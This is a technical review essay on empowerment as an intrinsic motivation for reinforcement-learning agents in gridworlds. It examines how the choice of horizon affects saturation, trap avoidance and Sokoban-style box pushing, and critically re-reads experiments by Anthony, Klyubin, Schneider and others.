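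Anthony and colleagues ran into this ceiling in their 2008 paper, whose second world is a network of 400,000 nodes. They started with three linked nodes and added the rest one at a time, linking each to three existing nodes, with a preference for those that already had many links. This produces a scale-free graph, in which a few hubs have many links and most nodes have few. They then compared closeness centrality with empowerment at horizons from 2 to 7.

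Two-step empowerment correlated strongly with closeness among the more central nodes, and three-step empowerment correlated even more strongly. At longer horizons the correlation weakened among the most central nodes because they had reached the maximum empowerment, which is 18.6 bits for 400,000 nodes. They reach it in few steps because the hubs put most of the network within a short distance of everything else. Anthony and colleagues call a world "boring" if the agent can do anything in it from any position.

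Moritz Schneider and colleagues show the same change on a grid in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*. They mapped one gridworld at horizons of 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps. Each run in this world lasts 32 steps, so the longest horizon counts everything the agent could do in a whole run. The map at that horizon is mostly uniform, which makes it the least informative of the four.

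Better sensors can also remove the differences in empowerment between positions. If the agent could sense every action it had taken, each action sequence would produce a different observation, and an agent with five actions would have 2.32n bits of empowerment over n steps, wherever it stood. Salge and colleagues call such problems the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because all-knowing and all-powerful agents find no structure in the world and need avatars with limited knowledge and power, as the gods did in the Trojan War. They leave how limited an agent should be as an open research question.

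### How researchers choose n, and what long horizons cost

Researchers often choose the horizon by hand. For each experiment in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), which applies empowerment to systems with continuous states, the researchers informally looked for the shortest horizon "necessary to achieve the desired effect". This is a reasonable way to build a controller, but it weakens the result as evidence, because the behaviour then comes partly from the experimenter's choice of horizon.

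Computation also limits how many steps can be counted. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) compares its own method with a greedy empowerment agent in a gridworld of four rooms. The researchers chose five steps so that the agent could take the other rooms into account while the computation stayed manageable. With nine actions available at every step, as in the middle of a room, there are 59,049 five-step sequences and 531,441 six-step sequences.

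Most of these sequences are redundant. In *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv describe a box puzzle in which 268 million possible 14-step sequences lead to only 229 states. To avoid this redundancy, they build the sequences one step at a time and, after each step, keep only one sequence for each state the agent can reach. In a world without noise this loses nothing, because what the agent can do next depends only on its current state.

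On an open board, a ten-step count then takes 3,350 one-step extensions instead of 9,765,625 complete sequences. In the 100-cell maze, each step requires at most 500 extensions, so even a 100-step horizon would take no more than 50,000. The work usually grows in proportion to the number of states instead of exponentially with n. With unreliable moves, a sequence can lead to several states and the shortcut is no longer exact, though Anthony and colleagues say it usually preserves the full empowerment value.

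A stricter version, "impoverished empowerment", keeps only a small, fixed number of sequences. In one test, Anthony and colleagues reduced 4,096 six-step sequences to four. The remaining sequences spread out from the agent, and very often one of them went through a doorway. A program can look much further ahead by repeating the process from the end of each remaining sequence, but the result is an approximation because it leaves out most of what the agent could reach.

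These methods make long horizons affordable, but they do nothing about saturation. An exact 100-step map of the maze is still flat.

### Starting with a small n

Anthony and colleagues suggested in 2008 that an agent in an unknown world should begin with the lowest possible n. If it detects no degrees of freedom at that horizon, it should raise n step by step or explore at random. This avoids saturation at the start and has little downside if the world has some structure nearby.

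Taken literally, the rule fails in the nine-cell corridor. An agent at the end finds a difference in empowerment at n = 1, takes one step and stops. It has no reason to raise n, because it can still detect that the cell it just left is worse.

A looser rule would raise n whenever no neighbouring cell is better. The agent then goes to the third cell with n = 2, to the fourth with n = 3 and to the middle with n = 4, and stays there however large n becomes. The same rule gets the agent out of the room in the earlier example, where a 3 by 3 room sits at the end of a 30-cell corridor and an agent with n fixed at 2 never leaves the room. When n reaches 3, the cell at the room's exit becomes better than the centre. Each further increase moves the agent one cell along the corridor, until it settles in the thirteenth cell, from which it can reach the whole world in 17 steps.

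Raising the horizon n gradually can work better than any single value, at least in these two small worlds. The experimenter no longer has to choose n, but still has to decide when the agent should raise it and when it should give up. On an infinite empty board, for instance, the generous rule would keep raising n forever.

In their later paper on box puzzles, Anthony and colleagues raise a related objection to fixed horizons. They think one value of n is unlikely to suit most worlds of any complexity, because different parts of a world may need different values. Their remedy adds a second horizon of m extra steps, which leaves two numbers to set instead of one. In a puzzle with a blocked door, raising m from 3 to 5 reversed the agent's preference.

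### Adding up the horizons

Schneider and colleagues avoid choosing a single n by adding up the empowerment values for many horizons, with less weight on the longer ones. They call the sum discounted empowerment:

$$\mathfrak{E}_\lambda(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{H} \lambda^k\, \mathfrak{E}_{k+1}(s)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and H is the length of a run. In the experiments, $\lambda$ was 0.95 and H was 32. One-step empowerment has full weight, two-step empowerment has a weight of 0.95, and the last term has a weight of about 0.19.

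The sum handles saturation well because a horizon long enough to make the map flat adds the same amount to every cell, which doesn't change their ranking. In the nine-cell corridor with $\lambda$ = 0.95, the middle scores 3.62 bits more than the end, whether the sum stops at a horizon of 8 or 800. Each cell also scores higher than its neighbour nearer the wall for any $\lambda$ above zero, as long as the sum includes the first four horizons.

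Schneider and colleagues compared horizons by measuring how quickly their agents later learned to reach set goals. The agents learned more slowly when n was too short or too long, but $\lambda$ had little effect. The researchers therefore kept $\lambda$ at 0.95 throughout and argue that discounted empowerment removes the need to find a suitable horizon for each environment.

That is true only when short and long horizons rank places in the same order, which they don't in the world with the room and the long corridor. For horizons up to 6, an agent can reach more cells from the centre of the room than from the twelfth corridor cell. At a horizon of 7 it can reach 15 from either, and from 8 to 30 it can reach more from the corridor cell. With a discount factor of $\lambda$ = 0.9, the centre of the room has the higher discounted empowerment, but with $\lambda$ = 0.95 the corridor cell does.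 The experimenter still decides how much the distant future counts, but by choosing $\lambda$ instead of n.

With $\lambda$ = 1, the sum is close to the formula that derives a cell's average distance from the number of cells within each number of steps, but it adds the logarithms of those numbers, which gives more weight to the small counts at short horizons. Adding up horizons therefore brings empowerment closer to centrality in the whole world, but only if the longest horizon covers most of that world, which removes the advantage of a purely local measure.

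### A horizon that ends at random

The measure that Ji and colleagues use also has a discount factor, but it is based on a single observation of the agent after a random number of steps, rather than a sum of separate empowerment values. The chance that this number is five or more is about 3 per cent with $\gamma$ = 0.5 and 77 per cent with $\gamma$ = 0.95.

Ji and colleagues computed empowerment maps for two 8 by 8 grids with walls and a door. With $\gamma$ = 0.5, the highest values in one grid were at the door, which was in the centre. In the other grid, they were in the middle of each of the two sides of the room. With $\gamma$ = 0.95, the highest values were at the door in both grids. When few steps are counted, an agent a few cells from the door rarely gets through it in time, so the space on the other side adds little to its empowerment. When more steps are counted, the agent can make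 use of both sides. Two values of $\gamma$ are too few to tell where the change happens or whether it is sudden.

A random clock also makes saturation gradual. In the three-cell corridor, the middle has 0.19 bits more than each end when $\gamma$ = 0.5. With $\gamma$ = 0.95, the middle has 1.391 bits and each end has 1.304, and with $\gamma$ = 0.99 the values are 1.531 and 1.505. The values for all three cells approach $\log_2 3$, or 1.585 bits, as the clock runs longer. The middle stays ahead, so an agent with exact values would still go there, but at $\gamma$ = 0.99 the difference is less than 0.03 bits. An agent that has to estimate empowerment from samples could easily miss it.

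## Does counting more steps make the agent avoid traps?

N-step empowerment counts the end states an agent can reach but ignores what the agent could do from them, so an end state in a pit adds as much as one in a large room. A longer horizon includes more end states, but one in a pit still counts as much as any other.

Suppose an agent in cell L can wait or drop into one of three pits, and can never climb out of a pit. It has four possible end states, or 2 bits of empowerment, however many steps it counts. Another cell, R, is at one end of an isolated three-cell corridor. An agent there has 1 bit over one step and 1.58 bits over two or more, because it can then reach all three cells. L therefore has higher empowerment than R at every horizon, although three of its four outcomes leave the agent stuck in a pit.

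What the agent does at L depends on its decision rule. Under greedy ascent, it stays there forever, because every action in a pit has the same result and the pits therefore have zero bits of empowerment. If the agent instead picks one of its reachable end states uniformly at random and goes there, it falls into a pit three times out of four. Otherwise it stays at L and chooses again, so the chance that it is still there after five choices is about one in a thousand.

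Those equal chances give the maximum in the empowerment formula, but Anthony (2017) points out in *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies* that they don't show whether the agent will keep control.

### End states, paths and later choices

Two states can have the same empowerment at every horizon even though one gives the agent more control. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) gives an example, simplified here. An agent enters one of two rooms and then moves to one of two final places. In the first world, each room leads to a different final place, and in the second, each room leads to both. The agent can reach two possible states after any number of steps, so empowerment is always 1 bit in both worlds. But the agent has more control in the second world, because it can choose its final place independently of its room.

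Turner and colleagues suggest that counting whole paths instead of end states might repair the measure. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a closed-loop capacity of this kind and notes that it is never lower than the version based on end states, because the end state is part of the path. In the example with the rooms, the first world has two paths and the second has four. Counting paths also changes the comparison between L and R:

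| Horizon n | Paths from L | Paths from R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 13 | 29 |
| 10 | 31 | 5,741 |

From L, the agent can only decide when to fall and into which pit, so each extra step adds three paths. In the corridor, it can keep changing direction, so each extra step more than doubles the number of paths. With this measure, a longer horizon does make the pits detectable, starting at three steps.

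Whether ranking L above R is a mistake depends on what the agent will have to do. Turner and colleagues prefer a measure called POWER, based on the best result an agent could get from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each cell has a random reward between 0 and 1, and only the agent's long-run average reward matters. The agent then goes to its best cell and stays there. On average, the best of four cells gives a reward of 0.80 and the best of three gives 0.75, so POWER also favours L. Four choices are better than three for an agent that has to settle somewhere once, even if most of them are pits. R is better for an agent that will face one task after another, because it can still reach the other cells after its first choice.

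Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, replace empowerment with the variety of the agent's future behaviour. In the simplest version, their agent maximises the discounted sum of the entropy of its own actions:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t H(A_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

If the agent will only ever have one action available from a state on, all these entropies are zero, so the state's value is zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues conclude that their agent naturally avoids death and has an implicit survival instinct. With a discount factor of 0.9, their formula gives R a value of 12.5 bits and L only 3.7.

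Even an agent already at L doesn't keep out of the pits. According to the same formulas, the best policy at L is to drop into a pit with a probability of 23 per cent at each step, because always waiting would give the agent's behaviour no variety either. The objective makes an agent avoid traps if it has enough other things to do.

### One-way steps

L and R are separate, so no agent has to choose between them. Now suppose a one-way step leads from R down to L. With a horizon of 1, an agent at R has three possible end states and an agent at L has four, so a greedy agent steps down and can never go back. With a horizon of 2, R has seven end states (the three corridor cells, L and the three pits), and the agent stays in the corridor.

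This holds more generally if moves are reliable, the agent can wait, and nothing in the world changes by itself. A step can't add to the states the agent can eventually reach, and an irreversible step removes at least the state the agent just left. So once the horizon is long enough to cover every reachable state, an irreversible step always lowers the count, and a greedy agent never takes one.

Counting more steps therefore makes a greedy agent avoid traps in such worlds, but it also makes the agent refuse irreversible steps that most people would take. For example, suppose a one-cell cupboard has a one-way door into a hall of 100 cells. With a very long horizon, the agent counts 101 reachable cells from the cupboard and 100 from the hall, so it stays in the cupboard, although it would leave with a short horizon.

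In many worlds, waiting doesn't preserve the agent's options. In the four-room gridworld of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, each step uses a unit of energy, and an agent without energy can no longer move. Their greedy five-step agent alternated between the middle of a room and the food, which it went to when its energy was low. Starvation reduces a five-step count only when the agent has energy for about five more steps, so the agent should survive only if food is close by.

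Anthony describes a similar success with a pole on a moving cart. Empowerment falls as the pole tilts and reaches zero when the agent can no longer recover it, and greedy ascent keeps the pole upright. These agents calculate empowerment after each possible move, and a move into a trap leads to a low value, so they avoid traps without any measure that assigns values to end states.

### Choosing whole sequences

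Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv wanted the agent to choose whole sequences of actions, which requires a score for each sequence. Their first attempt used impoverished empowerment, the bandwidth-limited version that keeps only a few sequences. The program divides the sequences into as many groups as the number of sequences it may keep, then keeps the one in each group that contributes most to the agent's present empowerment.

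In a world without noise, each of the K possible end states contributes $(\log_2 K)/K$ bits, split equally among the action sequences that lead to it. On an open board with four moves and no option to wait, only one six-step sequence leads to the cell six steps north, while 400 lead back to the start. The walk north therefore contributes 400 times as much as each round trip.

According to Anthony, the surviving sequences lead to the edges of what the agent can reach, because those end states have the fewest routes to them. The score doesn't measure what the agent can do once it gets there, so a remote dead end can score higher than the middle of a room.

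The program extended 16 surviving sequences five steps at a time, so it reached 15 steps after examining 33,792 sequences instead of more than a billion. But some of the 16 started in different directions and ended almost next to each other, which left fewer places for sequences that ended elsewhere.

Soft-horizon empowerment, which Anthony and colleagues introduced in 2014, addresses both problems with a second horizon of m steps. The program works as follows:

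1. It finds the states the agent can reach in n steps and keeps one sequence for each, or approximately so when moves are unreliable.
2. It extends each of these sequences with every possible sequence of m further actions and works out where the agent ends up.
3. It folds the results back onto the first n steps. For each n-step sequence, it averages the outcomes over all the continuations, giving each the same weight.
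4. It groups n-step sequences whose futures overlap. The experimenter chooses the number of groups.
5. From each group, it selects the sequence whose continuations together contribute most to empowerment over all n + m steps.

The averaging in the third step is

$$p(s_{t+n+m} \mid a^n) = \frac{1}{|A^m|}\sum_{a^m} p(s_{t+n+m} \mid a^n, a^m)$$

where $|A^m|$ is the number of possible continuations. This differs from simply making n longer, because the agent commits only to the first n actions. The last m actions serve to estimate what it could still do afterwards.

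The program uses the overlap to judge which sequences are alike. Without the second horizon, two end states are either the same or different, so the program is as likely to group distant cells as neighbouring ones. Suppose m is 1 and the agent has four moves. After two steps north, it can reach four cells with its next move. After one step north and one east, it can reach two of those four, and after two steps south, it can reach none of them. The program is therefore more likely to group the first two sequences together. Anthony and colleagues call this overlap "strategic affinity" and the groups "strategies".

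The grouping uses the information bottleneck, a method for compressing one variable while preserving what it reveals about another. With A for the sequence, G for its group and S for the final state, the program makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$I(G;A) - \beta\, I(G;S)$$

The first term favours groups that reveal little about which sequence the agent chose, while the second favours those that reveal a lot about where it will end up. Anthony and colleagues set the trade-off parameter $\beta$ to 3. Each time they used the method, they ran it 200 times because the result depends on a random start.

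### What the second horizon adds

Cell L shows how the second horizon affects which sequence the program chooses. There are four end states, so each is worth 0.5 bits. With m = 0, the program has one sequence for each end state, and all four score 0.5. It therefore has to pick one at random, and three times out of four the agent ends up in a pit. A larger n doesn't change this, because the program still has one sequence per end state.

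With n = 1 and m = 1, there are 16 two-step sequences. Only waiting twice leaves the agent at L, so that sequence gets the full 0.5 bits. Five sequences lead to any given pit: waiting and then falling, or falling at once and then trying any of the four actions. Each of these gets 0.1 bits. Waiting first therefore scores 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.8 bits and falling into a particular pit scores 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 bits, so the agent waits. One extra step is enough to avoid the pits here, and a very large m only changes the scores to 0.875 and 0.375 bits.

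The score can differ from the empowerment the agent will have after its first n actions. Anthony and colleagues tested the method on a player standing on top of a wall between two rooms. The player can drop into either room but can't get back up, and it can stay on the wall by trying to move along it. With n = 2 and m = 2, the method always selected two steps away from the wall, east in 51.8 per cent of 1,000 runs and west in the rest. Yet the player has 3.17 bits of two-step empowerment both on the wall and two steps away from it. Anthony calls the preference an artefact of how the method forecasts empowerment.

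The sharing rule explains the artefact. If the rooms are so large that their other walls don't matter, moving two steps east scores 0.59 bits, slightly more than the other ways down, while staying on the wall scores only 0.32. The player can still enter both rooms from the wall, but other sequences lead to nearly all the same cells, so staying there has to share the credit for them. Over three steps, the player can reach 19 states from the wall and at most 16 from any cell in the rooms, yet the method favours jumping down, which the player can't undo. A second horizon therefore protects an agent at L from the pits but does not make it cautious about one-way steps in general.

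### Three ghosts in a maze

Anthony and colleagues also tried soft-horizon empowerment in a maze based on Pac-Man, in which three ghosts chase the player. They removed the pills and points and measured only how many steps the player survived. After each of the player's moves, the ghosts moved in turn along the shortest path to the player's new position, choosing at random between equally short routes. A ghost treated a route as eight steps longer if another ghost was already on it. Without this penalty, the ghosts followed one another in a line and were easy to escape. With four ghosts, the player usually died too soon for the settings to make a measurable difference.

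The program selected one action sequence at a time. Anthony and colleagues varied n from 1 to 4 and m from 0 to 4. They ran 100 games from each of three starting positions for every combination, 6,000 in all.

With m = 0, increasing n did not help the player survive. The player survived longer with m = 1, and longer still with each further increase in m. Once m was at least 1, increasing n generally helped too, although n = 2 did better than the trend. Anthony and colleagues attribute this exception mainly to the layout of the maze and one of the starting positions. In the games they show in detail from one starting position, the player needed a combined horizon of three or four steps to survive, and the gains levelled off as n grew.

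These results separate the number of steps from how the program uses them. The program counts four steps whether n = 4 and m = 0 or n = 1 and m = 3, but it considers what the player can do after the committed actions only in the second setting.

Anthony and colleagues conclude that without a second horizon the player "only cares about his empowerment in the present moment", so reaching a state where it is dead or trapped seems as good as reaching any other. This describes their m = 0 player well, because it has one sequence for each place it can reach. These sequences all score about the same, so it chooses more or less at random, like the agent at L.

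But Anthony and colleagues also describe m = 0 as equivalent to "standard" empowerment, and their experiment doesn't show that standard empowerment fails in general. Greedy ascent counts the options that remain after a move, so it is closer to a player with a first horizon of 1 and a second horizon of n than to a player with m = 0. A move that lets a ghost catch the player leaves it with zero bits of empowerment, so a greedy player would avoid that move if it had a better one. They compared only different values of n and m, and did not test greedy ascent over states in the maze. Greedy ascent might do worse than their method there, but the failure at m = 0 isn't evidence that it would.

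The ranking of L and R also depends on whether deaths in different places count as different outcomes, and a longer horizon does not affect it. The maze has no special "dead" state. A player caught by a ghost can't move but still observes the board, so being caught in one corridor and being caught in another count as different outcomes, like the three pits. If an experimenter treated all three pits as a single state, L would have two outcomes and 1 bit, less than R's 1.58.

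The player also tended to keep a ghost in the cell directly behind it, and would often move back and forth between two cells until a nearby ghost got there. Anthony at first took this behavior for a programming error. The player didn't do this when other ghosts were close enough to surround it. Players of other games use a similar tactic, called kiting, to lead enemies around.

The same method that makes the player run from ghosts also gives it a reason to keep one close. A ghost right behind the player is completely predictable, which gives the player more control over what happens next. According to Anthony and colleagues, the ghost also lets the player die whenever it chooses, which adds to empowerment because death is one more outcome the player can bring about.

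Anthony and colleagues gave the player a model of the ghosts' algorithm, so it did not have to discover that ghosts are dangerous. For each of its own moves, the player drew four samples of the ghosts' possible next positions from this model. When no ghost had equally short routes to choose from, one sample was enough for a perfect prediction. The experiment therefore shows what a player can do with an accurate simulator of its enemies, and only over short distances, because the computation grows exponentially with m.

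Anthony's thesis contains another world with a trap, in which a gambler wins each bet with a probability of 0.4 and tries to turn a small balance into 16. The trap is bankruptcy, which ends the game. Anthony gave this agent a goal by adding a "paradise" to the world beyond the target, where every bet wins. With n = 1 and m = 2, the soft-horizon empowerment agent mostly staked its whole balance, even when a smaller bet would have been enough to reach the target, and 9 of its 15 bets were optimal. With m = 3, all 15 were optimal. At a balance of 12, for example, it staked only 4, so a loss would still leave it with 8.

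## Will the agent push a box that blocks its own way?

An agent that pushes a box into a corner may never be able to move it again, and one that pushes a box into a passage can shut itself in. But a movable box also gives the agent more states to reach, and the earliest experiment measured only this benefit. Klyubin and colleagues put one box on the open board and calculated 5-step empowerment for the cells around it.

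| Box | Does the agent sense the box's position? | 5-step empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Yes or no | 5.86 to 5.93 |
| Pushable | No | 5.93 everywhere |
| Pushable | Yes | 5.93 to 7.79 |

A fixed box next to the agent removes three of the 61 cells it could otherwise reach in five steps. The agent loses the box's cell and the two farthest cells in the line behind it, because walking around the box takes two extra steps. The remaining 58 cells give an empowerment of 5.86 bits. If the box is diagonally next to the agent, the agent loses only the box's cell, because it can reach every other cell by an equally short route. Sensing the box's position makes no difference, because the box never moves.

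A pushable box moves when the agent walks into it, so the agent can reach all 61 cells. If the agent has no sensor for the box, its empowerment is therefore the same as on an empty board.

If the agent also senses the box, each outcome is a pair of positions, one for the agent and one for the box. Suppose the box is directly to the agent's right. The agent can leave the box alone and end up on any of 58 cells. If it pushes the box one cell to the right, it has four steps left and can end up on any of 38 cells. Two, three, four and five pushes to the right add 22, 11, 4 and 1 pairs. The agent can also walk round the box and push it in other directions, which adds another 45 pairs. The total is 179 pairs, or 7.48 bits.

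The box's own cell has the highest value on the map, 7.79 bits or 221 pairs. An agent that starts on top of the box can step off on any side and push from there, but it can never get back on top. An agent that starts elsewhere can get at most 7.48 bits, the value beside the box.

Klyubin and colleagues call the box "an extra reservoir for empowerment". Under greedy ascent, an agent near the box moves next to it. With the box two cells straight ahead, the agent can reach 108 pairs, and one step closer it can reach 179. Once there, it has no reason to push. A push leaves it directly behind the box again, so on an endless board it can still reach 179 pairs, the same as if it had waited. The 2005 map therefore predicts that the agent will stay close to the box, but not that the agent will push it.

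### Rooms with several boxes

In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende mapped 5-step empowerment in four rooms. In an empty room, it was nearly the same everywhere except close to the walls. It was low around a fixed box and high near a movable one. In a room with a row of four movable boxes, it was highest around the row. The paper gives no numerical values for these maps.

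The rooms came from the 2013 survey by Salge and colleagues, who used them to discuss what the state should include. Leaving the box out of the state severely limits the agent's planning. Mohamed and Rezende give their agent an image of the whole room, and they argue that this removes the need to design the state by hand. Using the image is convenient, but it is still a choice about what to include, because every visible change now counts equally, whether or not it is useful.

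In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) put an agent in a closed 6 by 6 world with up to three blocks. The agent could push only one block at a time, and blocks could not pass through each other or the boundary. With three blocks and runs of 15 actions, average empowerment reached 7.1 nats (10.2 bits), equivalent to about 1,200 different states. Without blocks, the agent could reach at most 36 states, or 5.2 bits.

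Early in training, the agent learned only to go to different places. Later it learned to move the blocks too. In a typical run, it pushed one block down, walked round the next and pushed it up, and pushed the last one down. It then went on to its final cell.

This agent pushes boxes because its training rewarded it for reliably reaching many different final states, so its behaviour approximates the choice of actions that achieves the channel capacity. If it never pushed any of the three blocks, a run could end in at most 33 ways, because the blocks occupy three of the 36 cells. The greedy agent on the open board looks for a state with many options and can then stand still, while the agent in the block world uses its options in every run. Its reward doesn't penalise jamming a block in a corner, because that is one more final state. Gregor and colleagues do not report how often their agent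 did this.

### Pushes that the agent can't undo

Sokoban is a 1982 puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked target cells but can't pull them. *PACE* (2026), which uses the game to test planning, explains that this is why a single wrong move can make a puzzle unsolvable. A box pushed into a corner, for example, can never come out. Pushing a box against a wall is less drastic, but *Learning Local Forward Models on Unforgiving Games* (2019) notes that it can greatly limit where the box can go. The box can still slide along a straight wall, but the player can't get behind it to push it away.

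A closed 3 by 3 room with one box has few enough states to count them all. The table shows how many states the agent can reach when its horizon is long enough to cover every reachable state.

| Box's position | States in reach | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 72 | 6.17 |
| Middle of a wall | 24 | 4.58 |
| Corner | 8 | 3.00 |

If the box starts in the centre, the agent can push it to any wall and then along the wall into a corner. The box can therefore end up in any of the nine cells, with the agent in any of the other eight. Once the box is against a wall, it can only stay there or go into one of two corners. A box in a corner can't be moved, so the agent can change only its own position.

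A greedy agent with a long horizon never pushes the box in this room, since every push is irreversible and reduces the number of states it can reach. An agent with a short horizon may not detect this loss. Suppose the box is in the centre and the agent is next to it, against the middle of a wall. With a horizon of 1, the agent can reach four states whether it waits or pushes, so it is indifferent. With a horizon of 2, it can reach nine states if it waits and eight if it pushes. With a horizon of 3, it can reach 17 if it waits and 10 if it pushes. A horizon of 2 is therefore enough to make the agent leave the box alone, although it would need several more steps to push the box into a corner.

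A box pushed into a doorway may not block it permanently. If there is open floor on the other side, the agent can push the box through into the next room, walk round it and push it back. The doorway stays blocked only if something on the far side, such as a wall or another box, stops the box from moving on.

Refusing irreversible pushes can also keep the agent shut in. Suppose the agent is in the first cell of a ten-cell corridor, closed at both ends, with a box in the second cell. It can only wait or push, and it can never undo a push because it can't get to the other side of the box. With a horizon of 1, it can reach two states after waiting and three after pushing, so it pushes. It also pushes at every longer horizon up to 13. At 14 and 15 steps, the two options tie. From 16 steps on, it can reach 45 states after waiting and 44 after pushing, so it stays in its cell forever.

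Whether a greedy agent pushes a box out of its own way can depend entirely on the horizon. A longer horizon prevents a push that most people would regret in the 3 by 3 room, but it also prevents a push that most people would make at once in the corridor.

### The blocked door

Anthony and colleagues tested box pushing in 2014 with puzzles based on Sokoban. They removed the target cells, so the player had no goal. The player could move in four directions but had no action for standing still. If it tried to push a blocked box, neither moved and the step was wasted.

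In the smaller puzzle, a box stands in front of the doorway to another room. Anthony and colleagues expected that most people would begin by clearing the doorway if they had four moves to prepare for an unknown task. To see what a player without a goal would do, they used soft-horizon empowerment, which scores each sequence of n actions partly by what the player could still do in m further steps. With n = 4 there are 256 sequences, and they ran the program 1,000 times, each time having it select two.

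With m = 3, two outcomes made up 95.3 per cent of the total. The player had pushed the box aside, to the left or right of the door, in 48.1 per cent, and into the doorway, blocking its own way, in 47.2 per cent. The remaining outcomes were nearly the same, except that the player had moved one cell away from the box.

The program had to select two sequences in every run, each from a different group. If it selected one that clears the door and one that blocks it each time, each kind would make up half of the total, however much better one scored. The even split therefore doesn't show that the player can't tell the difference between them.

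Anthony and colleagues asked for two sequences partly to see whether the program would find both ways of clearing the door. Instead, it treated left and right as versions of the same strategy and selected the push into the doorway as the other sequence. They don't report a test of this puzzle in which the program had to select only one sequence, which would have shown the player's preference more directly.

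With m = 5, the player instead stood below the box without having moved it in 92.7 per cent of outcomes. According to Anthony and colleagues, the player can reach 38 states from there (5.25 bits), compared with 31 (4.95 bits) if it had cleared the door in either direction. This is because the player can still choose which way to push the box, a choice it loses by clearing the door.

In his thesis, Anthony describes this as a change of tactics "that was still sensible". That seems fair if the player will soon have a task, since it is ready to push the box either way. But the door is still blocked, and the experiment covers only a single choice of four steps, so it doesn't test whether the player would ever clear the door if it kept choosing this way. The agent in the corridor keeps the same kind of option open but never uses it.

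The 92.7 per cent figure is also odd. If all those outcomes are the same final state, both selected sequences must have ended there in at least 85 per cent of runs. The program should avoid this, because sequences with the same end state have the same future and belong in the same group. Anthony and colleagues don't discuss this, and say only that sequences that clear the door still fall into one group, and that the option with higher empowerment now represents it.

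### Three trapped boxes

The larger puzzle has three boxes, each in a small side room. The player can get a box out only by making the right moves, and a wrong push traps it permanently. This time the program had to select four sequences of 14 steps, with m = 5, and Anthony and colleagues ran it 100 times.

They counted a box as recovered if one of the four sequences got it as far out as 14 steps allow, and as partially recovered if it was one step short. For the top right box, recovery meant less than full retrieval, because the player can't get it through the doorway in 14 steps.

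| | Top left box | Top right box | Bottom box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fullest possible recovery | 81% | 43% | 69% |
| Fullest or partial recovery | 93% | 53% | 82% |

The selected sequences recovered all three boxes in 35 per cent of runs and at least two in 58 per cent. If these figures use the same standard as the first row of the table, every run recovered at least one box, because the three percentages in that row add up to 193, and subtracting 35 and 58 leaves 100. Every run moved all three boxes in some way.

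These recoveries are very unlikely to be luck. Of the 268 million possible sequences, only 13 recover a box as fully as possible, six for each of the top boxes and one for the bottom box. All the sequences lead to just 229 end states, so a fairer comparison is with a program that picks four of those states at random. That program would pick the state that recovers the bottom box in 1.7 per cent of runs, compared with the 69 per cent that Anthony and colleagues found.

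A likely reason the top right box did worst is that it is still in its side room after 14 steps. A box that has reached the main room can go to more places in the next five steps, and the program counts those places when it scores the sequence. Anthony and colleagues likewise take the top right box's lower figure as a sign that the horizon has to be long enough. The number of routes can't explain the difference, since the bottom box has only one.

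No player recovered all three boxes in a single attempt, because all four sequences begin from the same position and each recovery uses all 14 steps. The 35 per cent is the share of runs in which the four sequences together included a recovery for each box. Anthony and colleagues write that the program "reliably" selects such a set, which is a generous description of about one run in three, although counting partial recoveries would raise the figure.

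As at the blocked door, the requirement for different strategies affects the result. It favors spreading the program's four sequences over different boxes, because recovering each box leads to a different future. If the program could select only one sequence, it could recover at most one box, and the experiment doesn't show which box it would choose or whether it would recover one at all.

Anthony and colleagues also set the horizon, n, to 14, the number of steps they say it takes to retrieve the boxes, so the program did not have to discover how far ahead to look. The more impressive part of the result is that it found a few useful sequences among millions without being given the goal of retrieving the boxes.

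### Do these agents refuse to block themselves?

Empowerment-seeking agents are commonly said to avoid pushes that would block their way or trap a box. *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards* (2020) offers a similar intuition for robots. Knocking a box off a table should appeal to a robot that seeks novelty, but pushing or lifting the box should give higher empowerment because empowerment favours actions with predictable consequences. That argument doesn't apply to Sokoban, where every push has a predictable result, even a push into a corner. There, only the loss of later options can count against a push.

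The three-box puzzle best supports the summary, because a program that ignored lost options would have had no basis for favouring the few sequences that bring a box out. Counting states also supports the summary for greedy agents in worlds like the 3 by 3 room, if the horizon is long enough to include the loss.

An empowerment-seeking agent doesn't always avoid blocking its own way. With m = 3, the program regularly chose to push the box into the doorway. This is weaker evidence of a preference for blocking because the program had to select two strategies with different futures, and blocking the door is a good way to produce a different future. Still, the program didn't reject blocking moves outright. With m = 5, the player mostly left the box alone, so it neither blocked the door nor opened it.

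It is more accurate to say that the agent avoids irreversible pushes when its horizon is long enough to include the resulting loss of empowerment. This is clearer for greedy ascent than for soft-horizon empowerment. Such an agent would play Sokoban poorly, because when a target cell is in a corner, the player can never undo the push that wins.

More recently, Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi introduced object empowerment, which measures how much influence the agent has over a particular object. In the 2005 box world, if only the box's final position counts, an agent beside the box has 4.25 bits, because the box can end up in any of 19 cells. An agent too far away to touch the box has zero bits.

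Counting only the box's positions makes a trapped box easier to detect. In the 3 by 3 room, with the box in the centre and the agent ready to push, the box can be in either of two cells after one step, which is 1 bit. If the agent pushes it against the wall, the next step can't move it, and the value falls to zero. A greedy agent using this count would therefore refuse the push with a horizon of 1, whereas the ordinary measure gives a tie. Rasheed and colleagues added object empowerment to the reward in simple gridworlds to help agents learn to use tools when rewards are rare, not to test whether agents avoid trapping a box.

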